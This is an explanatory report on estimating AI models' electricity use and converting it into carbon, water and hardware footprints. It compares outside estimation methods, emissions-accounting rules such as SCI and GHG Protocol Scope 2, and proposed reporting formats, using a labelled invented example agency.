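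Response time shows how long one user waits, but not how many users the server is answering at once. Jegham and colleagues assume a batch size of eight for every model, arguing that operators keep batches below 16 so that responses start quickly. If the true size were 16, the estimate would roughly halve. The ML.ENERGY benchmark used far larger batches on one or two H100s, so eight may well be too low.

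The study's results show how much depends on the host. The study assumes that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B run on the same kind of server at the same cloud company, yet it gives 1.10 Wh for a short answer from the older model and 0.25 Wh for one from the newer model. Two models of the same size on the same hardware shouldn't differ this much. Most likely, the newer model's host had faster software or was serving a different number of users.

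Identifying hardware from speed is also unreliable. GPT-4o mini responded more slowly than the larger GPT-4o, so Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI was running it on older A100 chips. They supported this with a statistical test comparing energy estimates for OpenAI's service and Microsoft's. For longer answers, the difference was significant whether they assumed OpenAI used A100s or H100s. The test therefore confirms that the two services run at different speeds but doesn't identify the chip responsible. A newer chip serving too many users would also respond slowly.

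### Guesses built into software

EcoLogits is free software that estimates the footprint of each request a program sends to an AI service. Its inputs include the model's total and active parameters, the number of output tokens, the response time and the local electricity mix, according to Etalab's *environmental footprint*, which documents a French government tool that uses EcoLogits. The software estimates the server's energy use and multiplies it by power usage effectiveness (PUE), according to Haverford College's *Methodology* for a browser extension built on the same method. The estimate covers inference and hosting but leaves out training, networks and users' devices, according to the G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026).

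Outsiders have to guess the parameter counts of closed models. EcoLogits publishes its guesses in a spreadsheet, so users with better information can replace them. RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* reports that the project's online calculator carries repeated warnings about inaccuracy. Those warnings can easily disappear when another program does the calculation. Etalab's tool, for example, uses the total parameter count if an administrator leaves the active count blank. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so a blank field would make its active count 18 times too high.

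The company Scope3 guesses the size of closed models from their prices, on the grounds that larger models usually cost more. The CLEER project found that the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons, so price predicts which model uses more energy better than chance does, but it is a poor basis for choosing a supplier.

### Matching closed models to measured ones

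Sustainable AI Group released Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range (CLEER) on 29 September 2026. Of these methods, it relies most on new measurements. The group first ran more than 20 open-weight models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware. The group varied the hardware, the batch size, the serving software's settings and the way it split each model across chips in over 2,400 test runs covering 425 million tokens.

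The group then paired each closed model with the open models closest to it in observed performance and used them as proxies. Next, it projected the closed model's energy use onto the power curves it had measured in its tests. Finally, it produced a distribution that gives each model a range of energy per token.

The pairing is the weak point because a closed model that responds quickly could be a small one on crowded machines or a large one on nearly empty machines, and the two would use very different amounts of energy per token. The test runs show how much such conditions matter for open models, but they can't show which apply inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

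Gemini needs a separate procedure because Google runs it on its own TPUs, and outsiders have no tool for measuring the energy those chips use. Sustainable AI Group starts from Google's published figure for accelerator energy and adjusts it using Gemini's observed performance, the known power ratings of TPUs and assumptions about how Google deploys them.

CLEER's estimates for the same task differ more than 30-fold between models. On average, the most capable model in a company's range uses nearly four times as much energy as the lightweight ones, and newer models use no less than older ones. These comparisons use the same number of tokens for every model, so they leave out differences in answer length.

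Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* also converts energy into emissions. By default it assumes that a gas plant at the data centre supplies the power, at 640 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and that the building has a PUE of 1.45. Jegham and colleagues use 353 grams and 1.12 for OpenAI's models, which run in Microsoft's data centres. For the same server electricity, CLEER's defaults therefore give about 2.3 times the emissions. The gas assumption suits a data centre that generates its own power but overstates emissions for most others. Users can change both values, so anyone quoting the dashboard's carbon figures should say which settings they used.

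Anyone may reuse the code, or the documentation with attribution, but the licence limits the data to non-commercial use. A university can reuse the figures in a study, but a carbon-accounting firm needs permission to build them into its product. The group is preparing a separate data feed for such firms. It's less clear whether a company may use the free data in its own emissions report. Open databases that allow commercial reuse, such as Bahi's TokWatt, can't add CLEER's data under terms that allow commercial reuse.

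### Coding agents

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code calls the model many times for each request. Each call sends the model the whole history of the task, including the files the agent has opened and the results of the commands it has run. Most of that text hasn't changed since the previous call, so the provider caches the processed version and reuses it. Energy use depends on all the tokens the model processes, but the user sees very few of them.

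Claude Code records the exact number of tokens of each kind on the user's computer, so estimates for agents start from good data. The difficulty is assigning energy to each token. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, started from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 tokens of input. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for fresh input, and a tenth as much for cached text. Couch assumed that energy follows the same ratios:

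| Kind of token | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Fresh input | 390 |
| Output | 1,950 |
| Text read from the cache | 39 |

Couch's median session had 24 calls and about 592,000 tokens, and came to 41 Wh. A median working day, with two or three agents running side by side, came to 1,300 Wh. Couch chose the long-input case to be pessimistic. The same method would give about 21 Wh for the median session using Epoch AI's case with 10,000 tokens of input, and about 12 Wh using its short-query case. Couch admits that prices reflect business strategy as well as energy.

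Couch also tried to check the result against Anthropic's total power use. Scaling up from the company's revenue gives about 85 megawatts for inference, and Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's ChatGPT estimate, estimated it at more than 80. The agreement is weak support, because You's figure is also an estimate and Couch's energy rates come from You's earlier work.

In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026, on Skeptical Science), climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of heavier use. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. His best estimate of the energy used was 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh in total. The model wrote only 0.4% of the tokens, while 96% were read from the cache.

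The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about cached text. Hausfather assumed that reading a cached token takes 10% of the energy of processing a fresh one, with 1% and 25% as limits. At Couch's rate for fresh input, the cached text alone would use about 12 kWh at 1%, 120 kWh at 10% and 300 kWh at 25%. No provider has published the true figure. Hausfather compared three ways of converting tokens to energy and called them independent, but two of them, including Couch's, inferred energy from prices. Both put cached text at about a tenth of fresh input, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction.

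Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, fifteen times as much as Couch's. Most of the difference comes from how the two people work, since Hausfather's sessions processed around ten million tokens, about seventeen times as many as Couch's. A "session" is too vague a unit to compare, and we can infer little about the average user from two heavy ones. CLEER takes its agent workload from a public collection of coding sessions and estimates that a typical coding session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model. Bahi's ratio of about 440 compares one delegated task with a single short answer, so the two estimates don't conflict.

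### Comparing estimates with companies' figures

| Estimate | Main inputs | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | guessed model size, chip specifications | the model's size |
| Oviedo and colleagues | published speeds of open models | closed models run at similar speeds on full servers |
| Jegham and colleagues | response times, assumed hardware | each server handles eight requests at once |
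| EcoLogits | guessed model size, tokens, response time | the model's size |
| Sustainable AI Group (CLEER) | bench tests of open models, observed performance | similar performance means similar energy use |
| Couch and Hausfather | token logs, prices | cached text uses a tenth of the energy of fresh input |

Epoch AI published its estimate of 0.3 Wh, and Jegham and colleagues theirs of 0.42 Wh, before Altman gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. Neither team could have adjusted its method to match his figure, which counts in favour of their estimates.

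However, the estimates agree less closely than they seem to. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens per answer and Jegham and colleagues assumed 300, so their estimates per token differ by a factor of 2.3. Altman didn't explain his figure, so it can't be used to tell which estimate is closer. Like Oviedo and colleagues, both teams also assume Nvidia servers with a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts. If OpenAI's servers differ, the same error would affect all three estimates.

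Google's 0.24 Wh is a real measurement, but it is a limited test of outside estimates. It falls within Oviedo and colleagues' range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh, which is wide enough to include Altman's figure and both earlier estimates. Their paper came out after Google's, and it covers open-weight models on Nvidia chips instead of Gemini on TPUs. CLEER's Gemini estimates start from Google's disclosure, so comparing them with Google's figure does not test them.

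Open-weight models allow a stricter check because researchers have measured their energy use directly on test benches. Oviedo and colleagues list ML.ENERGY results of 0.21 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.04 Wh for the 70B version. These figures cover only accelerators. Multiplying them by about 1.7, the ratio of total to accelerator energy in Google's data, gives 0.36 and 0.07 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues' own estimates are close, at 0.39 and 0.09 Wh. Jegham and colleagues' estimates are 1.99 and 1.10 Wh, more than 5 and roughly 15 times the adjusted measurements. Commercial hosts may run the models under less favourable conditions than the bench did, but such a large gap suggests that Jegham and colleagues' good result for GPT-4o was partly luck.

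Oviedo and colleagues' estimate for Mixtral 8×22B is less accurate. They estimate 0.06 Wh and treat the bench result of 0.11 Wh as a match, but the same correction raises the bench result to 0.19 Wh, about three times their estimate.

Energy use is even harder to estimate for reasoning models. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 uses 10.6 Wh per long answer. ML.ENERGY measured 7.45 Wh on the newer B200 chip, which Oviedo and colleagues convert to 20.9 Wh on an H100 because the B200 generates text 2.8 times as fast. That conversion doesn't account for the B200's higher power draw. The same paper puts the B200's gain in computation per watt at 47–82%, which would give 11 to 14 Wh, closer to the 10.6 Wh estimate. The comparison is still inexact because the measured answers were longer than those assumed in the estimate.

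OpenAI's and Google's figures describe a typical chat query, the kind of use that needs the least energy. Neither company has given a figure for a long reasoning answer or a coding task, and as of August 2026 Anthropic had published nothing per prompt or per token. The estimates for Claude Code therefore can't be checked directly against a published company figure.

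## Converting electricity into carbon, water and hardware impacts

People who agree on how much electricity an answer uses can still disagree about its carbon footprint, because they use different rules to decide which power stations supplied the electricity and whether to count emissions from making the server. In the invented example, the public agency's chatbot uses 0.348 Wh per answer. Depending on the grid and the rules, its footprint per answer can be 0.13, 0.016 or 0 grams of CO2 equivalent.

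### The Software Carbon Intensity equation

An international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, covers this calculation for software. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* is the free online version, and its central equation is:

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

- E is the electricity the software uses, in kilowatt-hours. It includes machines that stand reserved but idle, and the building's overhead.
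- I is the carbon intensity of the electricity in that region, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour.
- M is the software's share of the hardware's embodied emissions, in grams.
- R is the number of functional units, such as answers, users or training runs.

A second formula gives the share of embodied emissions:

M = TE × (TiR / EL) × (RR / ToR)

TE is the hardware's total embodied emissions. TiR is how long the software reserves the hardware, and EL is the hardware's expected lifespan. RR is the amount of the machine reserved, for example the number of processors, and ToR is the machine's total. If a device has embodied emissions of 1,000 kg and lasts four years, an hour's use of the whole device accounts for about 28.5 grams.

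The invented agency's server gives 1,000 answers in six minutes, so E is 0.348 kWh and R is 1,000. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives round figures for grid emissions of 350 grams per kilowatt-hour in Germany, 20 in Sweden and 700 in Poland. Generating the electricity for one answer therefore emits about 0.122 grams in Germany, 0.007 in Sweden and 0.244 in Poland.

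Suppose that making the server emitted 3,000 kg and that it lasts four years, or 35,040 hours. The chatbot reserves all of it for 0.1 hour:

M = 3,000,000 g × (0.1 / 35,040) × (1 / 1) = 8.6 g

Manufacturing the server adds about 0.009 grams of emissions per answer, for a total of 0.130 grams in Germany and 0.016 in Sweden. It makes up 7% of the German total and 55% of the Swedish one, although the server is the same. This helps explain the range of published estimates cited by the Green Software Foundation, which put the embodied share of a data centre's emissions at around 10% to over 60%.

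The result also depends on how busy the server is. If the agency answers questions at this rate for eight hours a day and keeps the server reserved for the other sixteen, the embodied share triples to 0.026 grams per answer, and the electricity the server uses while idle adds further to each answer's footprint.

### The local grid or the contract

The equation needs a carbon intensity, and there are two established ways to choose one. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where a company operates (Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has chosen to buy. The GHG Protocol is one of the most widely used sets of rules for company emissions. Since 2015 it has required companies to report emissions from purchased electricity, which it calls Scope 2,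 by the location-based method and, if they have qualifying contracts, by the market-based method as well.

A company can make that choice by signing a power purchase agreement, which is a long-term contract for a plant's output, or by buying certificates. A renewable plant earns certificates for the electricity it generates and can sell them separately from the electricity. If the invented agency buys enough certificates to cover its use, its 0.122 grams becomes zero under the market-based method, even though the server still draws the same power from the same grid.

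The strongest argument for the market-based method is that it rewards something a company can control. A data-centre operator can commit to buying a wind farm's output for years, which helps the developer finance the project. A location-based figure gives no credit for this. The argument is much stronger for long contracts with new plants than for certificates from plants that would have run anyway.

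Electricity certificates can also change a company's reported emissions without changing its physical emissions. Microsoft's reported emissions rose 25% in a year. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) notes that the company attributed the rise mainly to new data centres and to a pause in buying "unbundled" certificates, which are sold separately from the electricity. Some of the increase is therefore an effect of accounting. The consultancy Carbone 4 argues in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that the current rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation.

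The location-based method is better for comparing AI models because the result doesn't depend on which certificates or electricity contracts a company buys. SCI excludes certificates and power purchase agreements, so companies can't use them to lower their scores. Google's study of Gemini reports electricity emissions by the market-based method, while Mistral AI uses the location-based method, so the two companies' carbon figures aren't directly comparable.

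A location-based figure requires the data centre's location, which users rarely know. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for companies that buy AI services, points out that providers route requests between data centres according to distance and spare capacity. An analyst also cannot simply use the user's national grid. ADEME's *IA generative, comment quantifier les impacts ?* (2026), from France's agency for ecological transition, states that two-thirds of French digital use depends on data centres abroad, on grids with a much higher carbon intensity than France's.

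Power generated at the data centre fits neither method well. About 30% of planned US data-centre capacity includes plans for on-site generation, nearly three-quarters of it from gas, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. A grid average leaves this power out. If the operator owns the gas plant, the emissions normally count as its own direct emissions. If another firm owns the plant, the emissions fall under market-based Scope 2, and there is no convention for allocating them to the AI service's customers.

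### Matching clean power by the year or by the hour

Under current rules, a company can use certificates from June to report zero emissions for electricity it uses in December (OneStop ESG, *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*, 2026). Under hourly matching, a certificate would count only against electricity used in the same hour. The GHG Protocol has also proposed a "deliverability" rule requiring the clean plant to be on a grid that could plausibly supply the buyer.

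Google already tracks its performance by the hour. Cruz reports that carbon-free power on the same grid matched about 65% of its electricity use in 2025, down from 66% the year before. If the invented agency, on the 350-gram grid, also matched 65% by the hour, the remaining 35% would emit 0.043 grams per answer at the grid average, whereas annual matching could give zero. Instead of the grid average, the proposed rules would require the agency to use the "residual mix", meaning the electricity that nobody else has claimed, or a fossil-fuel figure if no residual mix were available. At 640 grams for gas power, the result would be 0.078 grams per answer.

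Supporters of hourly matching argue that a solar farm can't run a server at night, so a claim to use clean power should reflect when the power was available. They also expect that buyers who need clean power at hours when it is scarce will pay for new plants to provide it. Companies that prefer annual matching reply that long contracts get new plants built, and that an hourly rule would make those contracts riskier and less valuable. A deliverability rule could stop them from paying for wind or solar power in distant regions with dirtier grids, where it might displace more coal. They also worry about the cost of collecting and auditing hourly data.

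A company that matched 70% of its electricity by the hour would report 70%. OneStop ESG stresses that the company would not fail the standard, a point that some opponents misunderstand. For data centres, which use a lot of power at night, hourly matching describes their supply more accurately. It is harder to say whether it would cut more emissions, because that depends on how many buyers would give up on contracts.

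### Average or marginal emissions

An average carbon intensity divides a grid's total emissions by its total electricity. A marginal intensity describes the power stations that respond when demand changes, and it can be very different. If a grid averages 20 grams per kilowatt-hour but meets extra demand from a gas plant at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, an answer from the invented agency would emit 0.007 grams by the average figure and 0.223 grams by the marginal one, a 32-fold difference.

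Average emissions figures work well for an inventory because, if every customer uses them, the customers' shares add up to the grid's actual emissions. They are also easier to find and check. Marginal figures are better for decisions, such as where to build a data centre or when to run a training job, because they estimate how the decision would change emissions. Short-run marginal figures cover only the response of existing power plants, while long-run figures also include plants that companies build or close because of the new demand. The long-run figure is more relevant to a data centre that will run for years, but it relies on a forecast of what gets built.

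Versions of the SCI standard differ on which type of carbon intensity to use. ISO's *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024) defines I as "location-based marginal carbon intensity". The current online specification accepts short-run marginal, long-run marginal or average intensity. Two developers could follow the online version correctly and get the two results above, so an SCI score means little without the intensity figure and its type.

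### The Scope 2 revision in late 2026

The GHG Protocol has been revising its electricity rules since 2022, but the 2015 rules still apply. It consulted the public on its proposals for hourly matching and deliverability from October 2025 to January 2026 and received nearly 1,100 responses. OneStop ESG reports that of the 909 respondents who answered on hourly matching, 22% were in favour and 70% gave little or no support. Among companies, 12% were in favour. Deliverability had somewhat more support, with 30% in favour and 59% against.

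These percentages partly reflect who replied. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, according to GHG Protocol, and many of them would have to pay for the hourly data. Nonprofit groups and academics were evenly split. The GHG Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, told the news site Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard" (*What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*). The votes on hourly matching don't fit that claim, though it may be true of the consultation as a whole.

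In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its technical group to work on several market-based approaches instead of one. The GHG Protocol will also merge its company standards with ISO 14064-1, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for company emissions. GHG Protocol (2026) plans to consult on the combined draft in the second quarter of 2027 and to publish in the fourth quarter of 2028. Allowing several approaches may satisfy more companies, but it would make their market-based figures even harder to compare.

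The board also voted seven to four to remove a proposed method for marginal impacts from the Scope 2 revision. Another group at the GHG Protocol is now considering how companies might report the effects of their actions in a separate statement. Gavin McCormick, co-founder of the nonprofit WattTime, supports this approach and told Trellis that it is cheaper and has more impact than hourly matching. This approach would give companies credit for clean power on fossil-heavy grids even if they have no operations there. Until the new standard is published, GHG Protocol advises companies that want to try this to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the impact of their actions separately, without subtracting one from another.

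Some of the data for an hourly rule will exist whatever the GHG Protocol decides. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. However, its new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation by the hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google is expanding its use of "granular" certificates, which track clean power hour by hour.

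| Invented agency, per answer | Electricity (g) | With embodied emissions (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid average of 350 g per kWh | 0.122 | 0.130 |
| Same grid, certificates cover the year's use | 0 | 0.009 |
| Same grid, 65% matched by the hour, rest at grid average | 0.043 | 0.051 |
| Same grid, 65% matched by the hour, rest at 640 g | 0.078 | 0.087 |
| Grid average of 20 g per kWh | 0.007 | 0.016 |
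| Same 20 g grid, marginal supply at 640 g | 0.223 | 0.231 |

### Missing hardware data

The 3,000 kg for the invented server is an assumption, and analysts of real servers often have to assume a figure too. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) reports that almost no good data existed on the manufacture of AI accelerators until about 2024, and attributes this to rapid changes in the products and manufacturers' lack of transparency. An accelerator's chips, memory, circuit boards and cooling parts also come from many firms, so even the company that sells it has to collect footprint data from its suppliers.

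NVIDIA has started to publish embodied emissions for its hardware. The *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg of CO2 equivalent for a baseboard carrying eight H100 accelerators, or 164 kg per accelerator. Memory accounts for 42% of the total. For the newer B200 baseboard, NVIDIA gives 2,274 kg, with memory at 49%. That total is 73% higher, but the B200 board can do 2.25 times as many 16-bit calculations per second, so embodied emissions per unit of computing capacity fell by roughly a quarter. The consultancy WSP calculated both figures, and a third party reviewed them. They exclude the rest of the server and any emissions after the baseboard leaves the factory.

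Morand and colleagues also list Google's life-cycle assessments of some of its TPUs and Dell's assessments of servers. Google doesn't publish enough technical detail on its most recent TPUs for outsiders to model them.

Independent researchers have filled some of the gap. ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, provides open data on eight graphics cards, with embodied emissions of 60 to 150 kg each. For some cards, the team took samples apart and analysed which elements they contained. For one version of NVIDIA's A100, the analysis changed the carbon result by less than 2%, but changed results for other impacts, especially the use of minerals and metals, by up to 33%. A generic database may therefore be good enough for carbon but poor for metals.

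Morand and colleagues cover many more cards with a simpler model. Their open dataset contains 174 NVIDIA workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024. To estimate the carbon footprint of making each card, they multiply the main chip's area and the amount of memory by separate carbon factors, then add the two results and a constant 33 kg for everything else. They find that this footprint has risen over the period.

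The trend is probably right, but the model may exaggerate it. It uses the same memory capacity per square centimetre of chip for every year, although manufacturers keep increasing it. At the model's rate of about 1.84 kg per gigabyte, the H100's 80 gigabytes would account for 147 kg, whereas NVIDIA's figure works out at 68 kg. The model also uses a fixed factor for the main chip, although newer manufacturing processes emit more per square centimetre. This may offset some of the exaggeration.

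Other studies are already reusing NVIDIA's numbers. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) uses 164 kg per H100 for a French model trained for 574,564 accelerator-hours, and acknowledges that this figure is partial in scope. Assuming the GPUs last four years, the SCI formula would assign about 2.7 tonnes of embodied emissions to that training. The true figure must be higher, since the servers also contain processors, storage and power supplies, and the hour count excludes failed runs and early experiments.

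### Direct and indirect water use

The SCI equation leaves out water, both the direct use for cooling and the indirect use at power stations. The Lucie study counts only the cooling water, as does Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per Gemini prompt.

Alex de Vries-Gao, who made the early estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT request, calculated from Meta's 2025 disclosures that the company's indirect use was roughly 24 times its direct use. De Vries-Gao cautions in Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* that nobody knows whether this is typical, because the other large technology companies don't publish comparable figures.

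If the ratio applied to Gemini, a prompt would use about 6.5 millilitres of water in total, and the gap with Mistral's 45 millilitres would shrink from about 170-fold to 7-fold. This is only an illustration, since Google's electricity supply differs from Meta's, but it shows how much of the apparent gap the difference in boundaries alone could explain.

Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, told Axios that it is "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies accountable for the water used to generate their electricity. A power station's owner chooses how to cool it and may well report that water use too. Gleick still called the question legitimate and thinks asking it would speed up a switch to renewable sources that use little water.

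The best reason to include indirect water use is that companies can reduce their direct use in ways that increase it. Operators are increasingly replacing cooling systems that evaporate water with ones that use more electricity. A company that does this and reports only direct use will show an improvement, even if power stations consume more water as a result. But combining the two into one figure makes it unclear where the water came from, and a litre matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. Reporting direct and indirect use separately, by location, would avoid both problems.

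### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (Mistral AI, 2025) presents one of the broadest footprint analyses of any commercial model. Carbone 4 analysed Mistral Large 2 with support from ADEME, and two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the analysis. It includes server manufacturing and all the electricity used in the data centre, with location-based carbon intensities. The per-answer figures exclude users' devices.

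| | Greenhouse gases (CO2 equivalent) | Water | Minerals and metals (antimony equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2, up to January 2025 | 20,400 tonnes | 281,000 cubic metres | 660 kg |
| One answer of 400 tokens | 1.14 g | 45 ml | 0.16 mg |

The last column weights each material by its scarcity relative to antimony, a scarce metal. A kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony, and a kilogram of copper counts as less than a milligram.

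Mistral AI labels the large totals as the footprint of training but also describes them as the impact of the model "after 18 months of usage", so it's unclear how much inference they include.

The announcement's most important omission is the electricity used. It also gives no carbon intensity, so outsiders can't calculate the energy from the 1.14 grams of emissions. If electricity caused all the emissions, the answer would have taken 3.3 Wh on a grid at 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 57 Wh at 20 grams. The real figure is lower in either case because hardware manufacture accounts for part of the emissions.

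The missing details also make the results hard to interpret. Per gram of CO2 equivalent, a single answer accounts for about three times as much water as the model does overall, and more than four times as much antimony equivalent. Perhaps Mistral AI serves users from a cleaner grid than the one it used for training, which would reduce the carbon emissions but not the hardware impact. The announcement doesn't name the sites, so readers can't check this.

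Mistral AI calls the study a first approximation and says it had to estimate the impact of manufacturing the accelerators, which makes up a significant portion of the total. Carbone 4 asks supply-chain companies, including NVIDIA, for better data. The outside review makes the results more credible than an unexplained number from a chief executive, but only the headline figures are public. Mistral AI promised to add the results to ADEME's public database later.

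The figure for one answer is "marginal", so it excludes training. If the 20,400 tonnes were all training, Mistral AI would have to serve about 18 billion answers before each answer's share of training fell below the answer's own emissions. There is no standard rule for spreading training emissions over a model's life. In an illustrative calculation for a company using a leading commercial model, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts training at 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on how many tokens the model produces before it retires. Mistral AI suggests that developers could be required to publish the impacts of training and of each answer, while the ratio of inference to the whole life cycle would be optional. Without that ratio or the number of answers served, customers can't work out how much of the training to add to their own footprint.

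## Writing the result in a common format

A reporting format would expose gaps like those in Mistral AI's announcement. Several groups have proposed formats, but they disagree about which details to require.

### Five proposals

BoAmps allows the most detail. It began at the telecoms company Orange, whose *CO2 reporting so as to setup a simple and resilient digital ecosystem* describes the aim as learning from experience how much energy each kind of task uses on each kind of machine. Orange's researchers then developed it with Boavizta, a French association that studies the footprint of digital technology. Each report has sections for the algorithm, data, hardware and measurements, and is written in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

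The project's guide, *Reporting of the AI's energy consumption*, also calls for measuring the machine's power draw for a few minutes before and after the task, so that readers can subtract its baseline power. SCI for AI, the second proposal, counts baseline power if the machine is reserved for the task, so readers need both the baseline and the total to compare results from the two proposals.

SCI for AI extends the Software Carbon Intensity equation to AI systems. According to the Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, the foundation ratified it in December 2025 after workshops involving more than 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Boavizta.

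The next two proposals are for research papers. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (Mozafari, Ma and colleagues, JMIR AI, August 2026) presents a minimum reporting dataset and comes with a browser-based calculator. *Position* (Chiu, for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference) proposes a shorter list of five metrics. The fifth proposal, *AI-CARE* (Santosh, Baride and Rizk, 2026), is a software tool that tracks a model's energy use as it runs and reports it beside the model's accuracy.

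| | BoAmps | SCI for AI | Mozafari and colleagues | Chiu | AI-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | anyone who runs a model and tracks its energy | developers and operators of AI systems | authors of papers | authors of papers | researchers, using the tool |
| What a complete report must contain | certain sections, with many optional fields inside them | emissions per unit of work within a set boundary | hardware, energy, grid, workload, footprint per request or per 1,000 tokens | energy, emissions, carbon intensity, PUE, region | performance, energy, emissions |
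| Can software read it? | yes, and a program checks it for errors | it sets a calculation, not a file format | the calculator produces text for the paper | proposed as fields in conference forms | software produces it, without a shared file format |
| Training | yes | yes, in the provider score | yes | yes | yes |
| Inference | yes | yes, in the consumer score | yes | yes | yes |
| Water | no | no | if known | no | no |
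| Hardware | list of components | emissions from manufacture | type, number, memory, source for manufacturing emissions | no | no manufacturing emissions |

All five are voluntary, so "must" in the table means only what the proposers expect of a complete report.

AI-CARE's energy readings are more useful than the numbers it derives from them. In their tests, Santosh and colleagues convert all electricity at 400 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, so the carbon figures rank models exactly as energy would. The tool can also combine performance and emissions into one score. By default, it weights them equally and scales each between the best and worst models in the test. If a test has two models and the more accurate one emits more, both score 0.5. Adding a third model can break the tie even though the first two haven't changed, so scores from different papers can't be compared.

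A detailed list doesn't guarantee a consistent boundary either. In one example from Mozafari and colleagues, a university cluster with eight accelerators uses 1,900 kWh in a month, with a PUE of 1.4 and a grid intensity of 250 grams per kWh. Their total of 665 kg is exactly the product of those three numbers. They list hardware manufacture as included, but the total omits it. At the rate they use elsewhere, 90 kg per accelerator over three years, it would add about 20 kg for the month.

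### The two scores in SCI for AI

SCI for AI sets separate boundaries for consumers and providers. According to the Green Software Foundation, the consumer boundary covers a system in operation, including the servers that answer requests, the software that distributes work among them, monitoring tools, storage, connections to other services and the user's side of the application. The provider boundary covers planning, data collection and cleaning, training, evaluation, optimisation, integration and retirement.

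The specification calls on providers to disclose both scores, according to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*. There are two so that each party gets a figure for emissions it can reduce. A company that rents a model can choose when and how often to run it, but can't change how the developer trained it.

The consumer score has a different functional unit for each kind of system:

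- one token for a language model
- one image for an image generator
- one second of video for a video generator
- one workflow execution for an agent
- one page for document analysis
- one inference for a classifier
- one character for machine translation
- one second of audio for speech recognition

Providers choose between reporting emissions per training token, per parameter and per FLOP (a single arithmetic operation), but each measure can mislead. If a developer doubles the length of a training run for no benefit, total emissions roughly double, but emissions per FLOP and per training token barely change. Emissions per parameter would reflect that waste, but they fall when a developer makes the model larger without a proportional rise in emissions.

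The two scores can't be added together because their units differ. *Towards Sustainability Model Cards*, by Jouneaux and Cabot, includes a sample record for GPT-3 based on published estimates, with about 450 tonnes of emissions for training and 1.4 grams for one answer. As a provider score, the training figure comes to 2.6 milligrams per parameter, which a customer can't use to work out the footprint of an answer. Converting it to emissions per answer would require the number of answers served, which is missing for both GPT-3 and Mistral AI's model. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) had called for a clear method of apportioning training emissions. Reporting separate scores avoids the need to apportion them, so that method is still missing.

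On paper, the provider boundary settles what "training" includes, but many published figures cover only the final run, which produced the released model. According to *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, the final run accounted for 50% of the project's emissions for the language model OLMo and 37% for BLOOM. For the speech model Moshi it accounted for 4%, so reporting the final run alone would understate the project's emissions 25-fold.

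The Green Software Foundation sets a good test for its Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) standard, which is that two teams working independently on the same system should get comparable figures. It also acknowledges that SCI scores are self-reported and that independent verification is not required.

### Testing the units

Emissions per token are convenient because providers bill by the token, so customers already have the count. The carbon-accounting company Watershed chose emissions per million tokens partly for this reason. But the unit makes wordy models look more efficient. Suppose the invented agency's answers average 300 tokens. At 0.348 Wh per answer, the chatbot uses 1.16 Wh per 1,000 tokens. A wordier model might use 600 tokens and 0.522 Wh to answer the same question, or 0.87 Wh per 1,000 tokens. It would appear 25% more efficient even though the agency would be using 50% more electricity.

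The bench results from Chung and colleagues show the same effect. The average reasoning answer used 25 times as much energy as the average chat answer, but only 2.6 times as much per token. Some of the extra tokens presumably improved the answers, which a per-token figure doesn't measure.

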